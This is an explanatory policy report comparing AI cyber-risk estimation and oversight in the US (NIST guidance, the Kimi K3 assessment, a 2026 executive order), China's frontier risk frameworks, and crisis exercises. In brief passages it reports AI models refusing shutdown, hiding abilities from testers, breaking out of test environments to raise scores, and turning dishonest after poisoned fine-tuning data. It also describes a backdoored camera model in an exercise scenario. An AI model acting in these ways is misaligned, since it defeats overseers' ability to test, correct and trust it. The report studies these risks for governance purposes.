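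The SaferAI team regards its results as illustrations and recommends them mainly for comparisons. Comparing two defences within the same model is much more reliable than comparing ransomware with espionage. If the team has the number of gangs wrong by a factor of five, the error is the same with and without a new defence, so it doesn't change which of two defences is better. The ransomware and espionage models have different errors, which may not cancel out. The nine results also don't add up to a total for cybercrime, because the scenarios cover only a small part of it.

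The best argument for using numbers is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, somebody has to re-examine the model. They propose publishing predictions before uplift experiments and comparing them with the results, and checking security companies' data for the predicted changes. Until someone has done this several times, nobody knows whether the ranges are too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place.

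### What nuclear and aviation regulators do differently

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five older industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that regulators in all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable.

Guidance issued in 1988 by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Murray and colleagues cite, limits faults that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Designers must also make sure that no single failure can prevent a safe landing, even if they calculate that the failure is extremely unlikely.

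American nuclear rules follow the same pattern. A reactor's safety systems must work even if any one component fails. The regulator also aims to keep core damage below one case in 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about one a century for 100 reactors. The regulator's first full probability study, in 1975, was heavily criticized for understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew part of its support. But the study had found that small, ordinary faults contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break designers had concentrated on. In March 1979, such faults led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had identified an important route to an accident even though its overall risk estimates were unreliable, and the SaferAI team hopes its own first attempt will do roughly the same.

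The fixed rules exist because a calculation covers only the failures that somebody thought of, and they also make the calculation more reliable. Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided that nothing can disable them together. Designers run the pipes along different routes to meet that condition, whereas the SaferAI team has to assume independence.

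AI developers lack comparable failure data. An airline can fly thousands of copies of the same valve for decades and count how many fail, while AI companies replace their models within months. Engineers also cannot work out a model's failure rate from its parts, as they do for an aircraft. Two safeguards may share a weakness, since a trick that gets a harmful request past a model may also get it past a second model that checks the answer. Crime data is also incomplete, because criminals do not publish their failed attempts and many victims do not disclose successful ones.

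For these reasons, Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI, so that regulators could demand firm guarantees about the worst outcomes. Regulators can already set fixed rules for the environment in which a model runs. For example, they could bar a model under test from the open internet unless a named person has approved access, without estimating how likely the model is to misbehave.

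## Threat profiles and pre-release testing in the United States

Almost a year before SaferAI published its method, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) proposed a simpler way to estimate how much harm a model might add. It is voluntary draft guidance for companies whose general-purpose models could threaten public safety if misused. It was written by the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the standards agency NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. Anyone can read the guidance and dispute it. In 2026 the US government began to influence when companies released their most capable models, but it has not published the criteria it uses.

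### From a threat profile to a release decision

The guidance deals with deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents. It gives developers seven objectives:

1. identify how people might misuse the model
2. plan how to manage that risk
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary
4. measure the risk
5. reduce it before release
6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it
7. disclose how the company manages the risk

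Before training a model, a developer studies similar models already in use, which NIST calls *proxy models*, to learn how people have misused them and how well their safeguards have held. It then writes threat profiles, each describing an attacker, the harmful task the attacker might accomplish, how the model would help, and how the task would lead to harm. A single ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a foreign state would use it differently.

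The developer then estimates how likely and how serious the harm is for each profile. NIST's cyber appendix distinguishes three ways a model could increase the harm from attacks. *Automation* lets each attacker make more attempts, *attainment* makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and *accessibility* lets more people take part.

NIST gives an example of automation. If a model takes over work that fills 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes only 80% as long, so the attacker can make 25% more of them:

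1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Suppose such attacks already cost victims $100 million a year. The model would add $25 million if attackers needed no time to supervise it and spent all the time they saved on new attacks. NIST warns that the effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more criminals. If the model also raised the success rate by 20% and the number of attackers by 10%, the three effects would multiply, and total harm would rise by 65% (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.65).

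A hypothetical company that expects only the first effect might plan its safeguards, such as watching customer accounts for signs of an attack, and then test the finished model. It starts with cheap automated tests and moves on to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. A *red team*, testers who play the attacker, also tries to get round the safeguards. From its results, the company estimates that the safeguards would prevent half of the extra attacks, leaving a risk of $12.5 million a year. NIST, like the EU's Code, suggests a margin of safety, so the company doubles its estimate, back to $25 million, to allow for what attackers may learn after the release.

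If the company tolerates no more than $20 million, it should add safeguards, limit the release or delay it. For example, it could let verified defenders use the model first, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. NIST cautions that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems no longer receive any. The company would have released the model on the same evidence if it had not applied a margin of safety. It chooses both the margin and the tolerance itself.

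NIST recommends calculating the risk of rare disasters separately, a step SaferAI had deferred in its cyber modelling. The developer multiplies the damage a disaster would cause by the amount the model raises its yearly probability. A model that raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 1.5% would add $50 million a year in expected damage, twice as much as the ordinary attacks in the example.

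### The problem of a moving baseline

All these estimates concern *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This is a sensible way to judge a single model, because its developer should not be held responsible for all cybercrime.

But the baseline rises with each release. The marginal-risk clauses in some companies' frameworks under the EU's Code have the same problem. If five companies release models in turn, and each model raises the existing level of harm by 10%, the total harm grows by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). NIST asks developers to update their estimates as the world changes, which keeps each comparison accurate but does not limit the total. A government could also compare every model with the tools available on one fixed date, to show how far the whole industry had raised the risk since then, even if no single company was responsible for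 most of the increase.

### Limits that NIST acknowledges

Testers may lack an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge. The most realistic tests can also be dangerous or unethical, such as having people try to make a chemical weapon with a model's help. NIST suggests compensating by making the testers' job easier, for instance by giving them more access to the model or dividing a hard task into parts. How much to help them is a matter of judgement, because they may miss a real danger if they get too little help or wrongly conclude that a harmless model is dangerous if they get too much.

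Companies also know less than governments about who has tried to carry out such attacks, so a company working alone could design a careful test around the wrong kind of attacker. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse therefore suggests that officials supply threat profiles for companies to use in their tests.

NIST also acknowledges the gap between tests and real use. A model that does well on one task may do badly on another that seems similar, and a danger that appears in an inexpensive test may disappear in a realistic one. Tests can also understate the danger, because attackers and security specialists worldwide adapt a model to new tasks after its release, and evaluators cannot reproduce that work in the time they have. NIST concedes that evaluators still need better methods to estimate how much this work adds to a model's abilities.

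Safeguards are equally hard to assess. A programmer trying to repair a flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it may send a model the same request, so a developer cannot block every harmful request without blocking some legitimate ones.

### What changed between the drafts

NIST published the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024, and more than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on it. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes: an appendix on test methods, the two appendices on particular dangers, advice for open models and for other businesses such as cloud providers, and more emphasis on marginal risk.

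In the first draft, a threat profile consisted of an attacker, a capability and a harmful task. The second draft adds the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and how much the model would help with each task, which makes a profile much closer to a complete risk scenario.

NIST left one important change off its list. The first draft recommended that developers set a risk threshold for each threat profile. The second recommends matching each expected capability with safeguards, and mentions only the company's general "risk tolerances". The invented company would have written down its $20 million limit before training the model if it had followed the first draft, but under the second it could choose the limit after seeing the estimate of $25 million. NIST may have thought the estimates were too immature to support fixed limits, but a developer that sets no limit in advance can more easily convince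 itself that a release is acceptable.

NIST published the second draft on 15 January 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March. It does not appear to have published a final version. The draft was based partly on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft was published, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

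### How CAISI tested Kimi K3

CAISI's work with American companies is mostly private. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed NIST to test major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has published more about Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of CAISI's methods and of how CAISI and UK AISI work together outside the international network.

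The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, a step it could not reverse. The institutes published their results on 23 July, and Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports.

The first of the institutes' two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in software that the Chrome browser relies on. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

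The second test was The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI led with the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models. That comparison is useful to officials who want to know how far China trails the United States, but it is less useful for judging marginal risk. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public uses them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal who cannot get round an American model's safeguards, the right baseline is GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was clearly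 more capable than that model. A criminal skilled enough to get round them would gain much less from Kimi K3.

The institutes acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. The test network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They also place models on an overall scale of cyber ability. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score on this scale is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

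The assessment measures only capability, the fourth of NIST's seven objectives. It has no threat profile and does not estimate how many criminals would use the model or what damage they would do. CAISI's evaluations also serve purposes other than preventing misuse. In December 2025, for example, NIST published CAISI's scores for how closely models' answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points.

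### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the administration's change of approach to this announcement. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI.

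*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

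The order is incomplete as a protocol because it has a threshold and a person who applies it, but does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming during those 30 days. It contains no standard that a model must meet and no procedure for delaying a release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

It is also narrower in scope than NIST's guidance. Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that helped people make biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluations. NIST, which wrote the published method, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was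 too short.

### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The suspension covered all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's statement in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone.

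A jailbreak reportedly triggered the government's action. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that Amazon told the administration about a way to use Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and that the White House feared China could gain access. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that the action might be the result of a "misunderstanding" about flaws in Fable 5. A threat profile could have narrowed this dispute by specifying who would use the jailbreak and what new capabilities it would give them. The government appears not to have published one.

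Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, ending a 19-day interruption, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had intended an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July news report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

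### Is it a licensing system?

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, an October Lawfare article, that these steps amount to licensing. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both present the same person's argument. The timing supports him. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and it waited for approval before going further. A company in that position could reasonably doubt that a request was optional.

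The evidence is still limited to two cases, and OpenAI agreed to the request. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His claim that the export controls contradict the order's promise not to require licences is weaker. The promise covers only what that section authorises, and another section preserves departments' powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore block a model without breaking the order, so the promise protects developers much less than it seems to.

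Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order, although it might have a claim under another law.

The House Republican Policy Committee warns that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write programs to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help. The UK institute's tests support this warning, at least for simulated networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. A White House spokeswoman,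 quoted by IAPP, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

Early access could help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities find some of their own weaknesses before criminals have the same models. The order directs officials to help these organisations obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government also acted quickly, whereas a law might have taken years.

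### What outsiders can check

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October Conner still could not establish which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose institute depends on companies' goodwill. The institute's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 show that some sharing continued, but they don't show on what terms.

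| | NIST's draft guidance | Kimi K3 assessment | 2026 access framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers considered | Examples published | None specified | Not published |
| Tests | Types described | Named, with scores and limits | Classified |
| Threshold | Left to the developer | None | Not published |
| Effect on release | The developer decides | None | Access is voluntary; other consequences not published |

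Some secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model on them, and NIST's published guidance recommends private test data for this reason. Publishing the tests could also show attackers what the government understands about their methods. Neither risk is a good reason to hide which models the framework covers, how long each review lasted or what officials decided.

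Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally. If one company's model scored 62% on the classified tests and waited a month, while a competitor's scored 65% and went on sale at once, the public would see only the difference in launch times, which could have many innocent explanations. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this discretion to favour a company in which he had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make such favouritism very hard to detect.

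The government could publish the outcome of each review and keep the test questions secret. CAISI published its scores for Kimi K3 only a week after the model's launch, along with the scores' main weaknesses, and included no instructions that would help an attacker. Inspectors with security clearance could check the classified part, including whether officials had set the threshold before they saw a model's results.

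Several bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give such decisions a legal basis. A 2025 civil rights bill would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act, which had not become law by 4 December, would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

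## Risk thresholds and emergency planning in China

The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to write detailed thresholds for catastrophic AI risk, which are public, whereas the US government kept its criteria for frontier models secret in 2026. The laboratory cannot make companies obey the thresholds. Chinese regulators can stop a chatbot from being released to the public, but their checks before release deal mainly with matters such as content, discrimination and reliability, and hardly cover weapons or loss of control.

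At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe and controllable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares that call with the existing rules and proposes ways to fill the gaps. The laboratory's thresholds could provide part of the early warning if regulators adopted them.

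### How the laboratory describes a scenario

The laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. Concordia and the model developer Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models in November 2026. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define the three parts of a risk scenario:

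- The *deployment environment* is where the model runs, who uses it, and which rules and oversight apply.
- The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It can be a criminal, but also an operator's mistake or the model's own misaligned behaviour, so it covers the accidents that NIST's guidance on misuse leaves out.
- The *enabling capability* is the ability that makes the harm possible if nobody adds further safeguards. Analysts look especially for bottlenecks, as the UK institute does.

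A hypothetical example shows why they need all three. A company's model can navigate a business's computer network. The company runs the model on its own servers, checks customers' identities and blocks suspicious requests, so of 1,000 criminals who would like to use it, only 50 succeed. If the company publishes the weights instead, those checks disappear. The model is so large that only 300 of the 1,000 can run it, but that is still six times as many criminals with the same capability.

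Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They accept that the largest models are expensive to run and alter, which limits the danger at first. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for people who could not have done that work themselves to download.

### Yellow lines, red lines and zones

A *red line* is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. A *yellow line* is an early sign that a model may be getting close to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already described the yellow line as the point above which basic tests are no longer enough and developers need stricter checks. The framework draws red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It places a model in one of three zones based on the model's position relative to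 the lines.

| Zone | Model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects |
| Yellow | Deploy with authorisation and extra safeguards, such as identity checks and filters | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to approved researchers first |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release |

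Yellow lines are easier to test than red ones. One red line for biology, which Zhang and colleagues quote, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The 2025 framework recommends benchmarks of biological knowledge and research skills for this risk, but the most serious decision in the system, what score means that a model lowers these barriers, still depends heavily on judgement.

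For open-weight models, the yellow zone is the hardest to manage. Identity checks and filters work only while the developer controls access, and anyone with the weights can undo safety training by retraining the model on a few harmful examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, including by retraining them for harmful tasks, and to judge the risk by the most dangerous version they can produce. Nobody can recall an open-weight model if it is found after release to belong in the red zone.

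The companion gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. In August 2026 the company, citing the risk of misuse, let approved security partners test the model first. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The example is useful but not independent, because Z.AI helped write the companion.

Tse and colleagues also use a fourth factor, *societal resilience*, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the other three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. This test is sensible for a service offered in one country, but published weights can be downloaded in any country. A developer that judged resilience by China's cyber defences could release a model that hospitals elsewhere were not ready for.

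The companion leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. That is a fair account of the evidence, but once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down a runaway copy on someone else's computer. A cautious developer would include the risk until somebody has studied it properly.

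### What the laboratory's tests found

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (July 2025) reported the first tests under the framework, which covered seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line. Every model stayed below the yellow lines for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, but most were persuasive enough to enter the yellow zone for manipulation. Chen and colleagues warn that limits in their methods may have affected these results.

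In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of the seven areas, all except biological and chemical risks and collusion between AI agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 models, seven open and six proprietary, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max. The text still describes the selection as including DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models, but none is on the list. DeepSeek's absence is a gap in a Chinese assessment.

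For cyberattacks, the team added 17 scenarios to its benchmark, which now has 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from their errors.

The manipulation tests measured how far one model could shift another's opinions. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. The team also developed training that reduced these shifts by up to 62%. This training could protect an AI agent that deals with other agents, but not a person talking to a persuasive model.

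The finding on deception matters most for companies that adapt models. When only 1–5% of the training examples were flawed, models also became dishonest about unrelated subjects. In a set of 10,000 examples, 100 flawed ones could be enough to cause this, and an ordinary check of a small sample could easily miss them.

Liu and colleagues also studied agents that store memories and build their own tools. Some learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed no clear decline in safety.

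The cyber results went out of date fastest. The laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, and within three months a model had completed all 32 steps of the UK institute's simulated attack on a small company, the kind of long task that the models tested in Shanghai had failed. In August, Concordia reported in its newsletter AI Safety in China that its risk monitor's indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results are a strong reason to repeat the laboratory's tests, but they do not place those models in a zone, because the monitor is separate from the laboratory's test suite.

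### The official framework and its revisions

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes a different document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It first appeared in 2024, and TC260 has revised it every September since, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The first version focused on faults inside AI systems and dangers from their use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 revision refined the risk categories and introduced principles for grading risks. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

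Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 of the framework was released on 14 September 2026. This version covers agents much more extensively than before. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which may go beyond what humans can predict and control. One of its principles repeats Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and adds laws and regulations.

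TC260 grades risks by factors such as how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The first two roughly match the laboratory's deployment environment and enabling capability. Scale of use helps predict the damage from an accident, but it is a poor guide to misuse because a terrorist group may want a model that has few users. The laboratory's threat source factor covers that case better.

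The framework is guidance and creates no duties, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, similarly thought that version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

The laboratory and the officials exchange ideas, but these exchanges have no legal force. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the regulator's website. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's recommendations on open-source models.

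### Which duties exist

| Document | Legal status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binding regulation | Registration and a security assessment before release |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 | Binding law | New language on monitoring and assessing AI risk |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Official plan | Puts AI security incidents on a list with earthquakes and infectious diseases |
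| Basic Security Requirements (2025) | Recommended national standard | Tests for 31 risks, and planning for emergencies |
| TC260's emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Ways to classify, grade and handle incidents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Types of risk and countermeasures |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (2026) | Voluntary framework | Yellow and red lines |
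| Mandatory frontier safety policies (2026) | Proposal by Zhang and colleagues | Thresholds with safeguards planned in advance |

The Interim Measures impose the strongest duty. They require providers of public-facing services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment. The Basic Security Requirements are only a recommended standard, but companies have good reason to follow them because they explain what to test. AI Safety in China interprets the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

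A February 2024 draft of the TC260 standard told providers to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the final version instead concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for catastrophic risks, and suggest that regulators could require the laboratory's own test suite. This requirement would be the first legal connection between the laboratory's work and the official system.

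Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. But only three of 13 developers had published risk evaluation results, according to a Concordia survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu (now Z.AI), also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had. Western companies broke the same promise, so the weakness applies to voluntary commitments generally.

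### From an alert to an action

Zhang and colleagues explain that China's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: the authorities try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for warning signs, then limit harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. TC260's guidelines apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

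Suppose a company's monitoring finds 40 accounts using its model to adapt the same piece of attack code. Under the guidelines, the company would classify and grade the incident, act to contain it and later review how well it responded, but these steps would begin after the attackers had already used the model to work on the code.

A real case in early 2026 followed a similar course. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February a national vulnerability database published a warning that attackers could take over the agent or that misleading instructions could make it act without permission. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misinterpret users' instructions and delete their emails or production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies,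 and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and shut them down if they behaved abnormally.

The authorities acted within weeks, without a capability threshold. They could do so partly because they have direct authority over state bodies. Such warnings and restrictions work less well against criminals, who will ignore them, or against a model that causes harm within an hour.

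The laboratory's zones classify models, which may not have harmed anyone yet, while TC260's severity levels classify incidents. A red-zone model that nobody has misused would therefore have no severity level. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's guidelines also do not explicitly address frontier risks.

Zhang and colleagues would connect risk thresholds to emergency planning by treating a test result as an early warning. Each developer would need a *frontier safety policy* to register a model. In it, the developer would name dangerous capabilities that its models do not yet have and the safeguards it will add when they do, as the EU's Code requires with its risk tiers. In the hypothetical case, tests before release would show that the model can carry out a network attack, and the company would have to restrict access before any of the 40 accounts could use it. Regulators could set the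 thresholds themselves or leave them to developers.

The proposal is strongest on prevention, which Zhang and colleagues compare to fire-resistant building rules rather than fire escapes. They acknowledge that prevention works only for dangers people can anticipate and measure, and that companies may under-report their results. For later phases, they suggest that computing providers cut off a model that is spreading by itself, that companies investigate failures without assigning blame, and that officials and companies hold regular table-top exercises, as governments in Europe and the United States have done.

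### The prospects for binding thresholds

A new standard would probably be the quickest way to put thresholds into effect, because the registration system already relies on TC260's tests. TC260's AI safety working group discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A national AI law would give thresholds a firmer basis. Chinese experts were circulating draft AI laws by October, but these drafts have no legal force.

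Official opinion on the most extreme risks is not settled. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of advanced AI, but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the biological risks of AI.

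## Crisis exercises with government officials

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese officials and companies to rehearse AI emergencies regularly, as some governments in Europe and the United States already do. Rehearsals test parts of a governance protocol that capability evaluations cannot, such as whether a minister who is told that a model has crossed a threshold knows that the decision is hers. GO-Science's shocks also test a plan against an unlikely event, but they are a desk exercise, in which nobody has to play the minister or decide before more bad news arrives.

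### How a crisis exercise works

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, developed the "Day After" method. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI crises, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In the reported runs, each player took the role of a senior member of the US National Security Council and spoke for that office's interests. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting.

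The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss their goals and where their options might lead. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first decisions in light of what they have learned. Some groups also use backcasting to work out what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the questions that decisions depended on, and the tools and plans the players wished they had.

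Players receive the facts in stages, so they have to commit to a plan early. Reviewers can then assess whether that plan left room to change course. The time limit also shows which information the players can do without.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published the script of an exercise it held during the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing for facilitators, describes a crisis that develops in three phases, at 2:30, 4:00 and 5:00 p.m. Criminals use a published flaw in an AI office assistant to steal a finance company's data. The players do not know that a state-backed group has also tampered with the training data of another model from the same supplier, which analyses an airport's security camera footage. When the cameras pick up a certain symbol, the model malfunctions, and a false alarm gradually empties the airport. A team that had assigned all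 its experts to the data leak at 4:00 would have none available at 5:00.

### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the Day After method in exercises with policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), published on 1 July, reports the results. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals carried out the attacks with FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded.

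The first turn tested whether ministers would use their power over a company they had promoted. They could press the company for information or try to restrict access to its model. But acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it and accepting the political and economic consequences of damaging a national asset.

In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would now achieve little, since criminals could download the rival model and run it themselves. The ministers had to rely more on measures that did not require a developer's help, such as protecting hospitals and power companies.

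The exercise's two turns resemble GO-Science's paired scenarios, in which AI has the same capability but the government faces different conditions. A measure that helps in both turns is a safer choice than one that needs a cooperative developer. The exercise was harsher than reality in one respect, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best private ones on cyber tasks. A real government would therefore probably have some months between the two turns, and restricting the first model could give it time to strengthen defences.

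### When an incident becomes a national crisis

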